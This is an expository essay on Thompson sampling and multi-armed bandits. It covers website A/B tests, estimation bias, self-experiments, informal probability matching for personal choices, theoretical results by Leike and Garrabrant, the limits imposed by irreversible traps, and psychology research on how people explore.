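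Branwen never ran a bandit on his site. In 2014 he tested BeeLine Reader, a tool that colours lines of text to guide the eye, and wrote that he wanted something like a bandit because he cared only about finding the best colour scheme. He hadn't studied the methods yet, and they were hard to set up on a site that serves fixed files, so he dropped the worst version by hand every week or two. Later on the same page, he recommended bandits for choosing among fewer than about 20 versions.

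Dropping versions by hand skewed the final totals in Branwen's 2014 test of six indentation sizes. He removed the 0.1em indent first because it was doing worst. Visitors who arrived later were less likely to stay on any version, so the dropped indent ended up with a success rate of about 19%, against about 17% for the four that ran to the end. This apparent advantage disappeared when he added the time period to the regression.

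### What adaptive allocation gains and costs

Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, argued that bandits suit online firms because the main loss from their experiments comes from showing some visitors a worse page. The visitors come anyway, so the firm doesn't have to pay for each one as a farmer pays for each test plot.

Scott simulated a site where one page converted 0.10% of visitors and another 0.11%. A conventional test with a 95% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4.5 million visits. Scott ran Thompson sampling until the posterior gave at most a 5% chance that switching pages would increase conversions by more than 1%. It picked the better page in 84 of 100 runs, and about two thirds of the runs lost fewer than ten conversions. A conventional test with the same 84% chance of success would have lost about 146 conversions. Part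 of this reduction came from stopping early, which some conventional designs also allow. In the other 16 runs, Thompson sampling picked the page that was 9% worse. With 100 visits a day, only 29 of the runs finished within a year, so this comparison is impractical for a site that small with either method.

Dropping a page after a poor start biases the estimate of its conversion rate downward. Suppose a tester shows a page to ten visitors, drops it if fewer than five convert, and otherwise shows it to 90 more. If the true rate is 50%, her final estimate will average 44.5%, because later data dilute a lucky start but she collects none after an unlucky one. Thompson sampling reduces an arm's share gradually, but it tends to bias raw averages in the same direction, which makes the gap between winner and loser look too big. Unlike the raw averages, a posterior from a sound prior and a correct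 model already allows for this, because it pulls estimates based on few trials towards the prior.

One remedy is to record the probability pₜ with which the algorithm could have chosen the arm on each occasion t, and to weight the results by it:

estimated rate = (1/T) × Σ rₜ / pₜ,

where the sum covers only the occasions when the user played that arm, and rₜ is the reward. This is right on average as long as pₜ is never zero. But a success on an arm with a 1% probability counts as 100 successes, so the estimate can jump around wildly. Guaranteeing each arm at least, say, 10% of plays limits this.

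A simpler remedy is to set aside a random fifth of visitors, split them evenly between the versions for a period fixed in advance, and use only their results for the estimate. Ordinary confidence intervals then apply, because earlier results don't affect which version those visitors see.

Uneven groups make a test weaker because the smaller group limits how precisely it can measure a difference. If two arms have similar rates, N visitors split into groups of n₁ and n₂ give about as much precision as 4n₁n₂/N visitors split evenly. A split of 950 and 50 is therefore about as precise as an even split of 190 visitors. In the Candy Japan simulation where 172 of 20,000 customers got the decorated box, the equivalent is 682. Those data were enough to shift customers away from the box but not to measure its effect well.

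**Changing traffic.** Scott describes a page that does slightly better on weekdays and another that does much better at weekends, when people buy. On a busy site, a bandit may settle on the weekday page before the first weekend. A fixed test can make the same mistake, but Scott thinks bandits are more likely to make it because they finish sooner. A tester who knows which factors matter, such as the day or the country, can add them to the model, much as Branwen did with time periods. For a tester who doesn't, Scott suggests a model in which each arm's success rate varies randomly between updates, so that one good day counts for less and exploration continues longer. Running the test for whole weeks also helps.

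### Carry-over in self-experiments

In a self-experiment, today's result may depend on what the person took yesterday, but the usual bandit model attributes it entirely to today's choice. If a supplement takes three days to work, a sampler that switches daily will attribute some of its benefit to the placebo.

The remedy is to assign the treatment in blocks, ignore the days when one treatment is fading and the other is building up, and treat each block as a single result, but this takes a lot of time. In the *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (2026), Branwen said a month or two of data may be enough for an effect that shows up the same day, but an effect that takes about three days to appear may need six months, and "nobody does 6 months". Six months is only 26 weekly blocks, which leaves a bandit little time to learn and then benefit. A fixed design that uses both treatments in random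 order within each pair of blocks is easier to analyse.

A bandit also makes blinding harder, because as it favours one treatment, the person taking it can begin to guess which one it is. Branwen found that expectations misled him even when he knew about the placebo effect. A friend or a program can handle the allocation, but if the two pills feel at all different, getting one of them nine days out of ten is still a clue.

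Sometimes a test isn't needed. Branwen randomised whether he took vitamin D in the morning or the evening, and found that evening doses made his sleep worse. He said he ran the test out of curiosity. If he had only wanted to sleep well, he would have taken it in the morning, which had no drawback for him.

### A short guide

1. Check whether any plausible result would change the decision, and whether the likely gain exceeds the cost of the test. Try this with a wider prior too. Branwen removed a search box from his site without testing it, because detecting even an optimistic benefit would have taken about 279,000 page views.
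2. Use Thompson sampling if results during the test matter, they arrive quickly, and many choices remain. Define the reward as what you actually want, after costs.
3. If only the final choice matters, use a best-arm method that keeps testing the leader against its closest challengers. With just two options, an even split is usually close to ideal.
4. If you need to know the size of an effect, split evenly, run all versions at the same time and fix the sample size in advance.
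5. To earn and measure at once, use Thompson sampling for most people and an even split for a random group.
6. If effects last beyond one choice, randomise blocks of time and leave gaps between them.

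## Using the rule for choices without a statistical model

People make many repeated choices without usable counts of successes and failures. Someone learning Spanish can spend her evenings on flashcards, conversation or reading, and she may have only a rough idea of which helps most. She can still use Thompson sampling if she judges the probabilities herself.

1. List the options and decide what would count as a good result.
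2. Judge how likely each option is to be the best. The figures must add up to 100%.
3. Draw a random number from 1 to 100 to pick an option at those odds.
4. Follow the draw and write down the result.
5. Revise the odds and go back to step 3.

Suppose she starts with 60% for flashcards, 30% for conversation and 10% for reading, and draws a random number from 1 to 100 each week. She uses flashcards if the number is 60 or lower, practices conversation if it is 61 to 90, and reads if it is higher. If the odds never changed, over ten weeks she would spend an average of six weeks on flashcards, three on conversation and one on reading, with a 35% chance of not reading at all.

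But the odds should change after each week. She estimates how many times more likely the result would be if the method she used were the best than if it weren't. She multiplies that method's odds by this factor, then rescales all three to add up to 100%. Here she doubles the odds after a good week and halves them after a poor one, which is right if the best method produces a good week two times in three and the others one time in three.

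| Week | Number drawn | Method | Result | New odds: flashcards / conversation / reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| 1 | 74 | Conversation | Good | 46 / 46 / 8 |
| 2 | 12 | Flashcards | Poor | 30 / 60 / 10 |
| 3 | 95 | Reading | Poor | 32 / 63 / 5 |
| 4 | 50 | Conversation | Good | 19 / 77 / 3 |

The odds in step 2 are each option's chance of being the best one, not its chance of going well. An option given 0% will never be tried, so she should leave a few per cent for any option she hasn't ruled out. If she redraws whenever she dislikes the number, her choices no longer follow the odds she wrote down.

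### How long to keep to one draw

A week may be too short. If the benefit of conversation takes four weeks to appear, and she draws each week with a 30% chance of choosing it, the chance that any given four weeks all go to conversation is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. She would do better to draw once for a four-week block and revise the odds at the end, as self-experimenters use blocks for the same reason, though this leaves her 13 draws a year instead of 52.

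*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of the rule in which the learner draws one possible world, commits to the best plan for it over an "effective horizon", and then draws again. The effective horizon is long enough to contain all but a small share of the discounted reward still to come. If each week counts for 90% as much as the one before and the small share is 5%, the effective horizon is 29 weeks, because 0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05.

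That is a long time to follow a wrong guess. In an example from the same paper, a learner starts a two-step detour that leads nowhere. Because she has committed to it, she also takes the second step, though she might have turned back if she had drawn a new guess after the first. For everyday choices, the shortest block that can produce a clear result is probably long enough.

### Rewatching films

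Some options lose value when someone chooses them and recover later. In *The Explore-Exploit Dilemma in Media Consumption*, Gwern Branwen asks how often to rewatch a favourite film instead of trying a new one. Rewatching it the next day is usually dull, but after ten years the viewer has forgotten most of it. Branwen guesses that people choose new films at least 80% of the time, and suspects that this is too often.

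Branwen simulated 30,000 viewings, or one a day for about 82 years. New films have normally distributed ratings with a mean of 7.03 and a standard deviation of 2, capped at 10. Watching a film halves its value, which then recovers to about 99% of the original over five years. Before each viewing, the simulated viewer draws a possible rating for an unseen film. If the draw beats the current value of every film she has seen, she watches a new one. Otherwise, she rewatches the best one available. If the best seen film is currently worth 8, she tries something new 31% of the time, and if it is worth 9, 16% of the time. She explores less as her stock of good films grows. The sampling rule eventually earned more than any of the ten fixed exploration rates he tried, from 10% to 100%.

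However, the simulated viewer knows the distribution of new films from the start and never updates it. She also knows how fast enjoyment recovers, and she learns a film's exact rating from one viewing. The result therefore supports how the rule adapts exploration to what is available, but it doesn't test how well the rule learns. A real viewer would also have to learn the recovery curve, which may differ between films. Branwen once watched *Memento* twice in a row and found it surprisingly good the second time.

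Branwen also notes that with a fixed lifespan, exploration should fall to zero by the end. The simulated viewer never stops exploring. About 7% of new films have the top rating of 10, and a film she has already seen never quite gets back to 10, so even on her last day she tries a new film at least 7% of the time.

### Garrabrant's argument

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, an essay in Scott Garrabrant's 2022 series *Geometric Rationality*, defends Thompson sampling for a learner with almost any set of hypotheses about the world. It compares three ways of choosing. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.6 to a hypothesis under which action A yields a reward of 5 and B yields 4, and a probability of 0.4 to another under which A yields nothing and B yields 10.

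- Maximising expected reward means always taking B, which averages 6.4 against 3 for A.
- Following the plurality means always taking A, because A is more likely to be the best action.
- Thompson sampling means taking A 60% of the time and B 40%.

Under the first method, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million probability can determine every choice if its predicted payoff is large enough, whereas under Thompson sampling it determines one choice in a million. Garrabrant counts the same resistance to extreme predictions as an advantage of following the plurality.

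Garrabrant then derives the matching from a single principle, which is to maximise the geometric expectation of the probability of picking the best action. To calculate a geometric expectation, raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply the results. If A is best with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, a learner who takes A with probability p scores

p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3.

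Matching, with p = 0.7, scores 0.543. An even split scores 0.5, and always taking A scores 0 because it has no chance of being right if B is best. Setting the derivative of the score's logarithm to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so the score is highest at p = 0.7.

The ordinary average favors always taking A, which picks the best action 70% of the time, compared with 58% for matching. So the derivation only helps someone who already has a reason to prefer the geometric average, and it's hard to see one for a single choice. The reason has to come from what the learner finds out over many choices.

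Garrabrant illustrates this with a walker whose best route is a forest path. She gives 90% probability to a hypothesis that wrongly predicts that wolves will eat her there but is right about everything else. If she maximises expected reward or follows the plurality, she never takes the path, so she doesn't discover her mistake. Under epsilon-greedy she would discover it, but she would never stop exploring.

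Exploring less and less often doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and she tests the path on day t with probability 1/t. There is a 29% chance that she tests it on none of those days. With Thompson sampling, she takes the path on each of those days with at least 10% probability, so she will eventually test it, and one safe walk refutes the hypothesis. This may take a long time, since the tenth such day is day 1,024. On the other days, the two hypotheses make the same prediction, so she doesn't explore.

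The argument assumes that the walker gives the true hypothesis some probability from the start, knows what she wants, sees how much of it she gets each day, and plans only one day ahead. It also treats being eaten as one bad day, after which she continues to choose. If she is 90% sure that the wolves are real, taking the path with a probability of 10% is reckless.

### Stakes, traps and last choices

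Thompson sampling picks an option with the probability that it is best, regardless of how bad it is otherwise. Suppose A pays 10 for certain, while B has a 0.6 probability of being an option that always pays 11 and a 0.4 probability of being one that always loses 1,000. B's expected value is 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −393.4. The rule picks B with probability 0.6, so using it for a single choice has an expected value of about −232, compared with 10 for choosing A.

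Trying B could still be worthwhile with enough choices left, because a good B pays 1 more than A every time afterwards. If one trial settles the matter, the number of later choices needed to repay it is

expected cost of the trial / (chance that B is better × gain per later choice).

Here that is 403.4/0.6, or about 672. If a bad B lost 5 instead of 1,000, the result would be only 9. Thompson sampling starts with the same 60% in both cases, however many choices remain.

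The odds refer to average payoffs, so if B instead lost 1,000 at random on 40% of occasions, the rule would never pick it.

Someone following the rule may also never choose an option that is nearly perfect in every case. In a version of an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm always pays 0.99, and one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With Thompson sampling, she never plays the safe arm, because another arm always pays more. Over 100 rounds she earns about 50 less than the best arm would have paid, while the safe arm would have earned her only 1 less. She could avoid this by treating "one of the 100 pays" as a single hypothesis and averaging within it, but then her choices depend on how she groups the possibilities. Garrabrant thinks the right grouping depends on context and gives no general rule.

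Leike and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the learner's whole history, so an early choice can affect all later rewards. They prove that if the true world is among a countable set of possibilities with positive prior probability, the expected gap between the learner's future reward and the best achievable from her current position goes to zero. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains the result by sorting possible worlds into three groups. In the first group, the best plan for each world is also nearly optimal in the real world, so drawing one does little harm. Worlds in the second group are too optimistic, and they lose probability when the learner follows their plans and gets less reward than they predict. Worlds in the third are too pessimistic, and they lose probability when she draws from the first group and gets more reward than they predict.

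This guarantee does not protect against irreversible mistakes, because it compares the learner with the best she can do from her current situation. If she falls into a trap where every action is equally bad, she meets the standard perfectly. Leike and colleagues point out that a learner who meets it in every possible world has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain "hidden treasure".

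Regret is the gap between her results and those of someone who chose well from the beginning, so it includes the loss from the trap. Leike and colleagues prove that average regret per round goes to zero, as the bandit bounds also imply, but they have to assume that mistakes are recoverable. A learner who has followed the worst possible plan for a long time must be able to switch to the best one and get nearly as much from then on as if she had followed it throughout. The proof also requires some conditions on how she discounts the future. Recoverability fails for a tenant who gives up a cheap flat she can't get back. If the flat was worth $300 a month more to her than any other, she loses $300 every month afterwards, however well she chooses.

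**Last choices.** On her last morning before changing jobs, the commuter has no use for new information and should take route B, which looks better. With Thompson sampling, she would still take route A 37% of the time, which lowers her chance of arriving on time from 0.50 to about 0.47.

Garrabrant accepts a version of this point in *local memes against geometric rationality*, suggesting that "maybe we shouldn't waste our time with exploration" if one approaching moment will largely determine how good the future is. Garrabrant adds that people should be careful about abandoning a well-practised strategy in the last round, because they are probably better at it than at the alternative. That is a reason to distrust a sudden change of method, but it doesn't mean that choosing at random would reveal anything useful.

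The simplest protection is to exclude ruinous options before drawing. This takes only a rough idea of the worst case, but it brings back the problem with the wolves, since someone who rules out the path never learns that it is safe. The user can often find out with less risk by looking for tracks, asking someone who has walked there, or trying B with a thousandth of the money.

Sampling among the remaining options makes sense only when a wrong choice would be about equally bad whichever option it was. If one mistake would be a hundred times worse than another, rough estimates of expected reward are a better guide than the odds of being best. Near the end, the user can compare the number of choices left with the number needed to make up for a trial, and switch to the apparent best option when too few remain.

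### How people explore

Psychologists have tested whether people explore in this way without instruction. With two arms and normal posteriors, Thompson sampling picks arm 1 with probability Φ(V/TU). V is arm 1's estimated average minus arm 2's, TU is the total uncertainty (the square root of the sum of the two posterior variances), and Φ converts the ratio into a probability. If V is 2, arm 1 is chosen 84% of the time when TU is 2 and 69% of the time when TU is 4. Greater uncertainty therefore makes choices more random. When the estimated averages are equal, Thompson sampling picks each arm half the time, even if one is less familiar, whereas UCB would favour the less familiar arm.

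Samuel Gershman used this difference in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018). In one experiment, people chose between an arm with a fixed payoff and one with a variable payoff, and in the other, both arms had variable payoffs. Gershman found signs of both kinds of exploration, and a mixture of UCB and Thompson sampling fitted the choices best.

Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, repeated the test with 31 people in a brain scanner, who knew which arms were safe and which were risky. The participants clearly favoured the risky arm when the averages were equal. In a direct test, the evidence that they chose more randomly when both arms were risky was weaker (p = 0.07). The fitted model was Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU), where RU is the difference in uncertainty between the arms and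 TU is their total uncertainty. Strict Thompson sampling would make w₃ equal to 1 and the other weights zero. The estimates were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005, all reliably above zero, so total uncertainty had some influence, but the participants weren't simply following Thompson sampling.

However, the estimates don't establish how closely people follow the rule. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave three bandit tasks to 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. In the two-armed task, the Thompson-sampling weight was 0.60 and the weight on V alone was about zero. But when they simulated choices and refitted the model, the estimates of these two weights were correlated at −0.79, so the two are very hard to estimate separately.

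People also didn't explore consistently from one session to the next. Their preference for uncertain arms had a between-session agreement of 0.30 in one task and 0.51 in the other two, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a task with four arms whose payoffs kept drifting, people avoided uncertain arms on average, although they would have earned more by seeking them out.

Several other studies find that people mix strategies. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found a mixture among 985 people, and those with more physical symptoms of anxiety sought out uncertain options less. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports that people combine demanding strategies with shortcuts such as choosing at random or trying whatever is new. According to *Cortical Microstructural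 Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, Thompson sampling with both shortcuts added was the model that best predicted new choices in an earlier study of the same task.

The amount of uncertainty may matter too. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people played 22 rounds in which they drew cards from pairs of decks on four tables to learn how the decks in each pair differed. They tended to choose the more uncertain tables when overall uncertainty was low, but not when it was above a certain level.

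None of these experiments asked people to write down the odds that each option was best and then follow a random draw, so they are only indirect evidence about the informal procedure. But they give reasons to distrust odds that just reflect which option feels attractive. Someone who dislikes uncertainty may underestimate the odds that an unfamiliar option is best, and someone who enjoys novelty may overestimate them.

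Moderate errors in the odds do little harm. If the right odds are 60, 30 and 10%, the Spanish learner picks the best method 46% of the time when she uses them and 42% of the time when she uses 50, 35 and 15% instead. She can detect larger errors from her records. If methods she rated at 10% keep producing good weeks as often as those she rated at 60%, her odds contain little information, and she should move them closer together.
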